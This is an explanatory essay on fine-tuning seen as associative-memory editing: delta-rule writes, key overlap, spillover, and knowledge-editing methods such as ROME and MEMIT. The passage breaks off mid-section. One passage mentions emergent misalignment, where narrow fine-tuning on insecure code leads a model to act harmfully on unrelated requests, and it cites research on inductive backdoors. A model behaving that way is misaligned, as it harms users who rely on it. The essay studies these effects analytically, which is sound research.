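# Fine-tuning as associative memory editing and what it predicts about generalization

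## How a weight matrix stores associations, and what fine-tuning does to it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already had long general training. A developer starts with a language model that can continue almost any text and adjusts its weights on a smaller set of examples until it produces the wanted behaviour. Companies use fine-tuning to turn text predictors into assistants and to teach existing models new facts or a new style. A model that has learned to answer one question differently will usually answer some other questions differently too, and developers would like to know which ones.

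Training changes a network's weight matrices, which are grids of numbers that the network uses to multiply one vector to get another. Since the 1970s, theorists have treated such a matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of patterns so that one pattern can be used to retrieve the other. In the memory view of fine-tuning, each training step writes new pairs into a matrix that already holds many, and the side effects of training come from new pairs interfering with old ones.

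### A matrix as a table of keys and values

Call the pattern that goes in the key, a vector k, and the pattern that should come back the value, a vector v. The outer product vkᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. To store several pairs in one matrix, add up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

A lookup multiplies W by a key q. Since (vkᵀ)q is just v times the inner product k·q, the result is

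Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (kₙ·q)vₙ

The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the inner product of its key with q. For keys of length one, the inner product is 1 when two keys are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal.

Suppose a small memory W stores two capitals, and each value is a score for "Paris" followed by a score for "Rome". France has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0), and Italy has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 3). The two keys are orthogonal. W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and looking up France returns (2, 0), exactly the value stored for it. If Italy's key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it still has length one, but its inner product with France's key is 0.6. The same storage rule then gives W the rows (2, 0) and (1.8, 2.4), and looking up France returns (2, 1.8). Paris still scores slightly higher, but if the inner product were 0.7, Rome would score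 2.1 and the memory would return the wrong capital.

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, named this contamination crosstalk and noted that it can either reinforce the stored data or work against them. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, derived the same matrix from the biological assumption that the connection between two nerve cells changes in proportion to the product of their activities. Recall then returns the wanted pattern plus noise from the other stored patterns, and Anderson calculated how much noise to expect. This kind of storage is now called a Hebbian write, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It adds the full outer product of value and key regardless of what the matrix already returns for that key, whereas a later refinement, the delta rule, stores only the difference between the wanted value and the one the matrix returns.

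A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal keys, but a memory that tolerates some crosstalk can hold far more. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked how many random pairs a d × d matrix can store if each key must give its own target a higher score than any other target. For large matrices, the limit is reached when d² = 2n log n, where n is the number of pairs. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can therefore store tens of thousands of pairs. The logarithm arises because the correct target must outscore even the highest-scoring of the other targets. This limit applies to the best possible matrix. For the plain sum of outer products, they proved success only with about four times as many matrix entries for the same number of pairs.

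Those figures assume random keys, but in language, related facts have related keys. In a small 1972 simulation, Kohonen stored two patterns on top of each other in a memory and recovered most of one from an incomplete piece of it, because a partial key overlaps with the full one. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) point out in *TANSAR* that correlation between keys causes both generalization to paraphrases and crosstalk. If a fact is stored under "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the overlap that lets "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" retrieve it will also leak part of the answer into questions about other towers. Abdulla and colleagues also found that the sentence vectors they used as keys share a large common component, which dominates the crosstalk unless it is subtracted first.

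### Where the memories sit in a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer alternates two kinds of block (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). A self-attention block moves information between positions in the text, then a two-layer feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running vector for each position, called the residual stream.

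Most work on stored facts has studied the feed-forward block. Its first matrix, the up-projection, expands the incoming vector. A nonlinear function then suppresses some of the numbers, and the second matrix, the down-projection, shrinks the result back to the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that many experiments use, the stream is 1,600 numbers wide and the expanded vector has 6,400 (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*). The expanded vector is the key, and the down-projection's output is the value. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the up-projection combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature, and the down-projection turns that feature into an output with a strong component in the direction of "in San Francisco".

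The designers of the transformer mentioned the resemblance to a key-value memory in 2017, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the memories hold. They sampled 160 cells from a 16-layer model with 4,096 memory cells per layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each cell most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every cell, such as text ending in a time range or text about television shows. The evidence about the cells' outputs was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a cell's value favoured most matched the next word of the text that activated it most in up to 3.5 percent of cells, compared with 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero.

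A typical input activated hundreds of cells in a layer at once, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single cell. One cell, then, is rarely one fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, drew the boundary differently. For Geva and colleagues, the keys are the rows of the up-projection, one per cell. For Meng and colleagues, the key is the whole vector that enters the down-projection, and the down-projection as a whole is a linear memory of the kind that Kohonen and Anderson described. This usage suits the study of fine-tuning better, because it carries over to any weight matrix: the key is whatever vector comes in. (Self-attention has keys and values of its own, which the model computes afresh from each text. They are a separate matter.)

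Meng and colleagues also had causal evidence for the location. They scrambled the subject of a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original internal activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. Averaged over 1,000 facts, restoring feed-forward output at the last token of the subject raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. The difference between feed-forward layers and attention is probably less clear in newer models. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and found that attention contributed strongly in roughly the first five layers. They treat the output matrix of attention as an associative memory too.

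Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since made the theory more exact. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, they proved that a feed-forward block is identical to a Hebbian memory of its own outputs if the similarity between inputs is measured in a suitably rescaled feature space. This would be just as true of a block with random weights, so the theorem guarantees that the key-value description is always available but leaves open whether training stored the facts as separate entries. Their analysis of a correct answer's lead over its rivals is of more practical interest. They split that lead into a signal from the matching key and crosstalk from all the other keys. In their experiments, a block inside a transformer became reliable only once the lead was comfortably above zero, because the keys it receives from attention are slightly noisy.

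Crosstalk is therefore normal in real models. Transformer keys are dense, meaning that most of their entries are non-zero, and they overlap, so recalling one memory mixes in values from others. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains this and describes an alternative network whose keys, unlike those produced by gradient training, have only about seven non-zero entries among 3,368 and so rarely collide.

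### What fine-tuning changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprise of a training token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it before learning it. A token given a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9 nats. Fine-tuning reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the training tokens, recomputed as the model changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as maximizing the summed log-probabilities of the target tokens, which is the same objective with the sign flipped. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the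 loss.

After many such steps, the initial matrix W₀ has become W₀ + ΔW. The size of the update is the Frobenius norm of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single outer product vkᵀ, this is the length of v times the length of k, so writing Italy into the toy memory above was an update of size 3. An update of a given size can consist of one outer product or hundreds of unrelated ones, so researchers also report the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the update uses.

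In full fine-tuning every weight may move. The cheaper method that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes W₀ and learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, with r much smaller than the dimensions of W₀. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the correction is initially zero. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices can have a full rank of 12,288, and that LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

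In a rank-one adapter, A is a single row and B is a single column, so BA is an outer product, just like one stored association. The adapter takes the inner product of the incoming key with A and adds that multiple of B to the output. Any input whose key has a component along A therefore gets pushed along B, even if a person would see no resemblance to the training examples. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the feed-forward blocks, so the success of LoRA does not by itself show that fine-tuning works by editing feed-forward memories. But the key-value description does not depend on the type of block. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a system of keys and values derived from its training examples.

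Spillover is any change in a model's behaviour on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a text in which joy has the colour vermilion, and the model then gave vermilion as a colour of sand and of polluted water. In emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in 2025, fine-tuning on a narrow bad task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave harmfully on many unrelated requests. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, starts from this finding.

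The colour case looks like textbook crosstalk, since questions about the colours of different things plausibly have similar keys. Emergent misalignment is the harder test of the memory view, because it is much less obvious what key a request for computer code would share with an ordinary conversation. Betley and colleagues offer an explanation after the fact for some surprising generalizations of this kind, but no general theory of which ones a given dataset will produce, and they suspect that such a theory may be difficult to find. Before fine-tuning, a developer has the training data and the untouched model, and can measure surprise and the overlap between keys without changing any weights. Can the developer use the data and the model to predict how large the change will be and where it will appear?

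## The view that each example writes its error at its key

In the strongest form of the memory view, each fine-tuning example writes its error at its key. One step of gradient descent on one example adds the outer product of the model's error and the example's key to a weight matrix. The size of the change therefore depends on how wrong the model was, and the change affects another input to the extent that its key overlaps with the example's. This follows from calculus for a model with a single matrix, but whether it holds in a network with dozens of layers is an empirical question.

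### From squared error to the delta rule

Suppose a matrix W returns Wk for the key k, and the wanted value is v. The error is v − Wk, and a standard measure of how bad it is takes half its squared length:

E = ½‖v − Wk‖²

The gradient of E with respect to W is −(v − Wk)kᵀ. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the update is

ΔW = η(v − Wk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule. Irie and Gershman derive it this way and contrast it with the Hebbian write vkᵀ, which comes from maximizing the inner product of v and Wk instead. That objective has no maximum, since a longer output in the right direction always scores higher. With a key of length one and η = 1, a Hebbian memory that starts empty and receives the same pair twice returns 2v. The delta rule stores v the first time and changes nothing the second time, because the error is then zero.

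A memory with two inputs and one output can show the side effects. Let W = (1, 0), which returns 1 for an old key (1, 0). We want it to return −1 for a new key (0.6, 0.8), which has length one and an overlap of 0.6 with the old key. Because of this overlap, the memory already returns 0.6 for the new key, so the error is −1.6. With η = 1, the delta rule adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28), and W becomes (0.04, −1.28). The new key now returns exactly −1, but the output for the old key, which was not used in training, has fallen from 1 to 0.04. This change of −0.96 is the error, −1.6, times the overlap, 0.6.

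The same calculation works for any other key q:

change at q = η(v − Wk)(k·q)

A Hebbian write of the same pair adds −1 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves W at (0.4, −0.8). The new key then returns −0.40 instead of its target of −1, because the write adds −1 to the 0.6 that the key already returned. A second Hebbian write overshoots to −1.40. The old key still returns 0.4 after one write, so the Hebbian write disturbed it less than the delta rule did, but only because it changed W less. The delta rule is accurate at the key it trains but does nothing to preserve the outputs at other keys.

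The memory has room for both pairs, but training on the old pair again corrects an error of 0.96 and moves the new key's output from −1 to about −0.42. If training keeps alternating between the two pairs, each error is 0.6 times the previous one, and W approaches (1, −2), which returns 1 for the old key and −1 for the new one. Knowledge editing methods are designed to solve for such a matrix directly.

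### Where the rule comes from

Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, carried out this procedure by hand on a machine called Adaline. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four array of switches, each of which sent in +1 or −1, and read the error from a meter. The operator then adjusted 17 gains, one for each switch and one for a constant input, so that each removed a seventeenth of the error. This is the delta rule for a key with 17 entries of +1 or −1. Widrow and Hoff noted that teaching the machine a second pattern could disturb the first, whose error would then be "small but not necessarily zero".

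Widrow and Lehr report in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990) that the delta rule existed for several months before anyone noticed that it follows the gradient of the squared error. The original idea was to correct the present error while disturbing earlier responses as little as possible. An update along the key is the smallest change in the weights that makes the correction. In the example, the delta rule's update has size 1.6, whereas moving the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −2) would take an update of size 2 but leave the old key's output at exactly 1. Widrow and Lehr claim minimal disturbance only on average over earlier patterns, and the example shows that the smallest change in the weights can do a lot of harm to one particular memory.

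Psychologists came to the same rule from experiments on animals. *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972) presented a model of learning that *Keeping it simple* (Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2020) describes as an accidental rediscovery of Widrow and Hoff's rule. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, an animal in this model learns from an outcome only if the outcome is surprising, and the predictions from all the cues present add together. The model accounts for blocking, in which an association learned first prevents a later one from forming. Let the two inputs of W = (1, 0) stand for a light and a tone, and let an output of 1 mean that food is coming. The light already predicts food, so if light and tone appear together and food follows, the key is (1, 1), the memory returns 1, and the error is zero. The tone therefore gains no weight,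 however often the pairing recurs, whereas a Hebbian write would have given it a weight of 1 on the first trial.

More recently, some sequence models have incorporated the delta rule. In a fast-weight network, a design from the early 1990s, one network updates a matrix inside another as the model processes its input, so the matrix acts as short-term memory. Early versions used Hebbian writes, which DeltaNet (2021) replaced with the delta rule. Irie and Gershman report that the delta rule has consistently outperformed the purely additive version across many tasks, including language modelling. A later variant, Gated DeltaNet, also lets old contents fade.

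Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, use a gated delta rule to give robots a memory of what their cameras saw earlier. They found they had to modify the rule because all the patches of a camera image arrive at once. Writing the patches one after another would make the memory depend on an arbitrary order, as in the example above, where the pair taught last is recalled exactly and the other is not. They therefore solve for one update that fits all the pairs in an image together as well as possible while keeping the memory close to its previous contents.

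Titans, another recent architecture with a memory that learns while it reads, measures surprise by the gradient of the memory's loss. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in reinforcement learning for the difference between a predicted observation and the real one. Both meanings are close to the error, which is a vector, whereas surprise in nats is a single number that does not always grow with the error.

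Engineers designed the matrix in all these sequence models to be a memory. The models' success is good evidence that error-correcting writes make a better memory than Hebbian writes. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where nobody designed the weight matrices to hold separate associations.

### The same write for a language model

Language models learn from cross-entropy rather than squared error, so the derivation needs one more step. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, supply it. Each possible answer y has an output vector u_y, and its score for the key k is the inner product of u_y with Wk. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the training answer is a, the loss is −log p_a. Its derivative with respect to a score is p_y for every wrong answer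 and p_a − 1 for the right one. Each score depends on W through u_y kᵀ, so adding up the contributions gives

ΔW = η(u_a − ū)kᵀ, where ū = Σ p_y u_y

The vector ū is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The formula has the same form as the delta rule, with u_a as the target value and ū as the current output. When the model is already almost certain of a, ū is close to u_a and the write is close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues call this a Hebbian increment because it is an outer product like the ones that built the memory. But the vector it stores is an error, so it behaves like the delta rule when an example is repeated.

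Suppose the two-input memory has two answers, "yes" with the output vector +1 and "no" with −1. At the new key, W = (1, 0) returns 0.6, so "yes" scores 0.6 and "no" scores −0.6. The softmax gives "no" a probability of 0.23, a surprise of 1.46 nats. If "no" is the training answer, ū is 0.54 and the error is −1.54. One step with η = 1 takes the output at the new key from 0.6 to −0.94 and raises the probability of "no" to 0.87. The old key's output falls from 1 to 0.08, so the memory goes from 88 percent "yes" to nearly undecided on a question that was not in the training data. A second step on the same example starts from an error of only −0.27. The error never reaches zero because a softmax never gives any answer a probability of one, so further training keeps writing smaller and smaller amounts.

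For another input with key q, the score of any answer y changes by

η × [u_y·(u_a − ū)] × (k·q)

The bracket depends only on the answers and the model's current expectation, while the last factor depends only on the two keys. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the formula by training the model to place an invented city, Bergadena, in Greece. That write also raises Greece's score for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan. If the model predicted Italy for Bergadena before training, then ū contains a large share of Italy's output vector, and the same write also lowers Italy's score for Milan. A random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee can produce an equally strong write, but its key should barely overlap with Milan's.

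### Three predictions

The size prediction is that larger errors write larger updates. Kaplan and colleagues give the Frobenius norm of a single write as

‖ΔW‖ = η‖u_a − ū‖‖k‖

Surprise affects the first length, that of the error, but its effect levels off. The right answer's share of the error is 1 − p_a, which is 0.5 for a token with a surprise of 0.69 nats and 0.999 for one with 6.9 nats, so ten times the surprise only doubles the share. Above a few nats, a single step is nearly the same for a surprising token as for an extremely surprising one. The error's length also depends on how the model distributes the rest of the probability, even when the surprise is the same. If the output vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the error has a length of about 1.41 when nearly all the probability is on one wrong answer, and about 1 when it is spread thinly over thousands of wrong answers.

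Surprise has a stronger effect over a whole training run than on the first few steps. In the two-answer memory, giving "no" a probability of 90 percent requires an output of about −1.1. If "no" starts with a surprise of 6.9 nats, the output starts at 3.45 and has to fall by about 4.6. If it starts at 13.8 nats, the output has to fall by about 8. For a single key of length one, that fall equals the size of the total update. The first steps are almost equally large, but the more surprising answer needs more steps. An experiment that trains for a small, fixed number of steps should therefore find a weaker relation between surprise and update size than one that trains until the model has learned every example.

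Under the overlap prediction, spillover follows the inner product of the keys, so an input whose key is orthogonal to the training key should not change at all. In the first example, the key (−0.8, 0.6) is orthogonal to the training key (0.6, 0.8), and its output is −0.8 before and after the delta-rule write. The size of an update therefore does not show where its effects will appear. Kaplan and colleagues make this point about training penalties that keep ΔW small. The norm of ΔW does not depend on the keys of other inputs, so such a penalty cannot target the memories most at risk.

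The direction prediction is that the change at every other input lies along u_a − ū, toward the trained answer and away from what the model used to expect at the training key. General damage, such as garbled text or random wrong answers, would not fit this pattern. A negative overlap reverses the direction. For example, the key (−1, 0) returns −1 before the delta-rule write and −0.04 after it, so its output rises while training lowers the output at the new key. In practice, the prediction needs most overlaps to be positive, which is plausible if keys share a large common component, as Abdulla and colleagues found for the sentence vectors they studied.

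The direction of the errors also affects how writes add up. Suppose a thousand examples all have the same small overlap with some unrelated input. If their errors point in unrelated directions, most of the pushes cancel, and the total is only about 32 times a single push (roughly the square root of 1,000). If the errors all point the same way, the total is 1,000 times a single push, minus the reduction as the errors shrink during training. A dataset in which every answer has the same character should therefore affect unrelated inputs much more than a dataset of miscellaneous facts, even with equal surprise and equal overlap. This is probably the best reason to think that the memory view could apply to emergent misalignment, where thousands of examples share one fault.

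### What is exact and what is assumed

Part of this account is true of every neural network. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates a general result about any linear layer with input k and any differentiable loss that depends on the layer's output. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to the weights is gkᵀ. Peng and colleagues call k the write address and −g the write signal. Backpropagation supplies a g for every layer, so a plain gradient step changes every weight matrix in a transformer by a sum of such outer products, with one term for each token position in each training example.

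That each example writes its error at its key follows from the chain rule, so no experiment could refute it. But the result means less in the middle of a network than at the end. In the toy memory, the error is the wanted output minus the present one, but a training example does not specify what the twelfth layer of a language model should output. For that layer, −g is only the direction to move its output to lower the final loss, and it depends on all the layers above.

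The memory view becomes a hypothesis when someone uses the model's errors and key overlaps from before fine-tuning to predict how it will behave afterward. This prediction depends on three assumptions.

The derivation holds k and q constant while W changes. In full fine-tuning, the layers below W change too, so the same text then produces a different key. Even a small change in the key can matter. In the first example, W returns 0.04 for the old key after the delta-rule write. If training also rotates that key by about 12 degrees, to (0.98, 0.20), W returns −0.22, and the answer changes sign. The original W would have returned 0.98 for the rotated key, so the rotation would have been harmless without the write. A forecast that assumes fixed keys misses this combined effect.

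**The steps are small.** For a single linear layer, the effect of one write is exact at any step size. The effect of many writes is harder to calculate because each depends on the error at that step. Errors measured before training therefore predict the first update well, but the last one less well. In the softmax example, the first step cuts the error from −1.54 to −0.27, so multiplying the first error by ten would greatly overestimate the combined effect of ten steps.

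The optimizer can also break the link between error and update size. Most developers fine-tune with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. On the first step the two are equal apart from sign, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by the full learning rate, whether the error was −1.6 or −0.016. On later steps, the size of the update depends on how large the gradient is compared with other recent ones. The size prediction therefore applies to differences between examples in the same run, and much less to differences between a run on surprising data and a run on familiar data.

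Kaplan and colleagues extend their formula to many layers by treating each layer separately and assuming that the final score is a weighted sum of what each component returns. The total effect on another input is then a sum of terms, each with its own key overlap. In a real transformer, each layer processes the output of the one before, so a write in an early layer may change the answer to one prompt but not another, even if both prompts send the same key into that layer. A fuller calculation would also compare how the outputs for the training example and the other input depend on the layer, which leads to the rival view that whole gradients have to overlap.

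Kaplan and colleagues regard their account as qualitative, and expect it to predict which facts are more at risk than others but not the exact amount of forgetting. The memory view as a whole can fairly be held to the same standard. It would be in doubt if surprising and familiar data produced equally large updates under comparable training, if inputs with orthogonal keys changed as much as inputs with similar ones, or if the changes were unrelated to the trained answers. A large model has dozens of places to measure a key, and after the fact one of them may well show an overlap that fits. A prediction therefore counts for much more if the researcher picks the layer before looking at what changed.

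## Knowledge editing as the same write with old memories protected

Knowledge editing replaces a fact in a trained model by directly calculating a change to its weights. The most studied methods pick a layer in advance, treat its down-projection as a linear memory, and write a new value at the subject's key. The write follows the delta rule, with an added correction that reduces its effect on the keys the model normally uses. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this correction. Because these methods treat the layer as a memory, they are a fairly clean test of the memory view.

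### Writing one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in the 2022 paper where they also traced facts to the middle feed-forward layers. Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

ROME first computes the key, k. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averages the vectors that enter the chosen down-projection at the last token of the name.

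Next it finds the value v. With the weights fixed, it replaces the layer's output at that token with a free vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model answers "Paris". The resulting vector is v. During the search, a penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was before, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a landmark.

The last step is a constrained least-squares problem. The new matrix must return exactly v for k, and among all the matrices that do so, ROME takes the one that changes the outputs for other keys least, measured by the sum of squares. Nobody has a list of the keys under which a model stores its memories. Meng and colleagues therefore collected keys from Wikipedia text and computed C, the average of kkᵀ over that sample (its uncentered covariance). The solution is

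ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first factor is the error, as in the delta rule. If C were the identity matrix, the formula would be the delta rule with a step just large enough to remove the whole error. Otherwise, C⁻¹ shrinks the components of k that ordinary keys use heavily and stretches those that they rarely use. The change at any other key q is the error multiplied by

(qᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

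Spillover still follows an overlap between keys, but one measured after this rescaling.

### What protection does to the size of an update

In the two-input memory W = (1, 0), the delta rule made the new key (0.6, 0.8) return −1 but cut the old key's output from 1 to 0.04. Suppose that ordinary text contains the old key (1, 0) nine times as often as the key (0, 1). ROME's formula then gives a write that mostly changes the second weight. As the old key becomes more common, the write approaches (0, −2), which leaves the first weight unchanged.

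| Write | ΔW | Size | New key returns | Old key returns | Key (−0.8, 0.6) returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Delta rule | (−0.96, −1.28) | 1.6 | −1 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| ROME, old key nine times as common | (−0.16, −1.88) | 1.89 | −1 | 0.84 | −1.8 |
| Old key fully protected | (0, −2) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The fully protected update is a quarter larger than the delta rule's but doesn't change the output for the old key, so a larger update can spill over less. It also reaches the matrix (1, −2) in one step, while alternating training only approaches it.

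The last column of the table shows a drawback of protection. The protected write changes the output for the orthogonal key (−0.8, 0.6) from −0.8 to −2, whereas the delta rule left it unchanged. This happens because protection shifts the change out of the directions that C covers and into directions that it does not.

Protecting an old key requires a much larger update when the new key is similar to it. If the new key were (0.99, 0.14), almost the same as the old one, it would already return 0.99. Changing that output to −1 while fully protecting the old key would take an update of size 14. This update would also greatly change the output for any unprotected key with a component along the second input.

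Some optimizers include a similar correction. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) multiplies a layer's gradient by two inverse matrices (*NysAct*, 2025). The output-side matrix comes from the covariance of the output gradients, and the input-side matrix comes from the covariance of the inputs, which gives it the same form as C⁻¹. Kwon, Kim and colleagues proved in *Moir* (2026) that the output-side matrix would make no difference to an exact edit like ROME's, because the constraint already fixes the whole output at the new key.

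A plain gradient step has kᵀ where ROME has (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so ordinary fine-tuning lacks this protection. Adam does not add it, because it rescales updates using gradients from the fine-tuning data alone. Even K-FAC would protect old memories only if its input covariance came from old data.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Let the new keys be the columns of a matrix K, and their errors the columns of a matrix R. MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new memories together, which gives

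ΔW = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

λ sets how much the old memories count, and a typical value is 15,000. For a single fact, this write has the same direction as ROME's but makes only part of the correction, and a larger λ makes that part smaller. For many facts, the KKᵀ term also accounts for overlaps among the new keys, which a simple sum of separate writes would ignore.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector the model should have at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each write, MEMIT runs the model again to recompute the keys for the next layer.

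Gupta and colleagues showed that ROME and MEMIT solve the same problem, ROME with a hard constraint and MEMIT with a soft one. When they restricted MEMIT to one layer and one fact, it matched ROME almost exactly, with a combined score of 92.34 for both on GPT-J. They also derived a hard-constraint version for editing facts in batches. This version requires the new keys to be independent, and the calculation was often so unstable that they had to soften the constraint slightly.

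### How far edited models behave like memories

For single edits, the results fit the memory view well. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, and tested 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. After a ROME edit, the new answer outscored the true one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the question. For neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the original answer is correct, the true answer outscored the new one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent in the unedited model.

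Fine-tuning a single layer with Adam also reached 100 percent on the edited statements, but the true answer remained more probable than the edited one for only 40.4 percent of neighbours. Limiting how far each weight could move raised that figure to 70.3 percent but cut success on reworded questions from 87.9 to 48.7 percent, as one would expect if the same overlap produces both wanted and unwanted generalization.

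The neighbour test also bears on the direction prediction, because it counts a failure only when the trained answer becomes more likely than the true one. So the neighbours that fine-tuning damaged had moved toward the trained answer. In one example, after either of two rival editing methods changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist. ROME made the same edit without changing Millikan's field.

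ROME also edits facts in only one direction, which makes sense for a memory that looks things up by key. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle does not teach it that the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle, because the second statement has a different subject and so a different key.

Besides using C, ROME differs from the fine-tuning baseline by picking the token at which to write and searching for a value. These comparisons therefore do not show how much of its advantage comes from protecting old memories.

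Results for large numbers of edits are more mixed. MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J in one batch, and the model then recalled 96.7 percent of them. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. When Meng and colleagues made the same 10,000 edits one at a time with ROME, the model recalled 21.0 percent of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

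Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed this decline edit by edit. At first, nearly every new ROME edit succeeded, while the model gradually lost neighbouring facts and earlier edits, though more slowly than under constrained fine-tuning. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit disabled the model, which lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do simple classification tasks. On average, these disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

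Crosstalk predicts the slow erosion, since ROME's C comes from Wikipedia text and gives no special weight to the keys of earlier edits. The sudden collapse looks more like a fault in the original ROME, because Gupta and colleagues report that a revised version does not cause it.

Long series of edits also inflate the weights. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked the L1 norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, which measures how large its entries are. The norm grew by 317 percent over a series of ROME edits and by 61 percent with MEMIT, whereas fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27 percent. (A matrix can change a lot without its norm growing, so the last figure does not show that fine-tuning barely moved the weights.)

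Xu and colleagues preserved over 70 percent of the model's general abilities by shrinking each write. In the two-input memory, however, the larger write was safer for the old key. The results differ because Xu and colleagues shrank the value and left the key side of the write unchanged. If two writes use the same key direction, the smaller one does less damage everywhere. A larger write is safer only if the extra size comes from avoiding the keys that matter.

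Kwon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that protection follows the formula, because they changed only the text used to estimate C. Their editor was AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts writes to directions the sampled keys do not use, as in the last row of the table. When they estimated C from Wikipedia, 20,000 edits left Qwen3-8B's encyclopedic knowledge nearly intact, but the model solved only 10.9 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. When they estimated C from text the model had generated itself, starting from random tokens, it solved 79.9 percent. With the Wikipedia estimate, the damage fell on abilities whose keys are rare in an encyclopedia, just as it fell on the unprotected key (−0.8, 0.6).

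### When an edit distorts related representations

Editing can also damage facts that the editor was supposed to protect. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in three random rings. Each fact specifies which entity is a certain number of places from another on one of the rings. The model learned 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the ring, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

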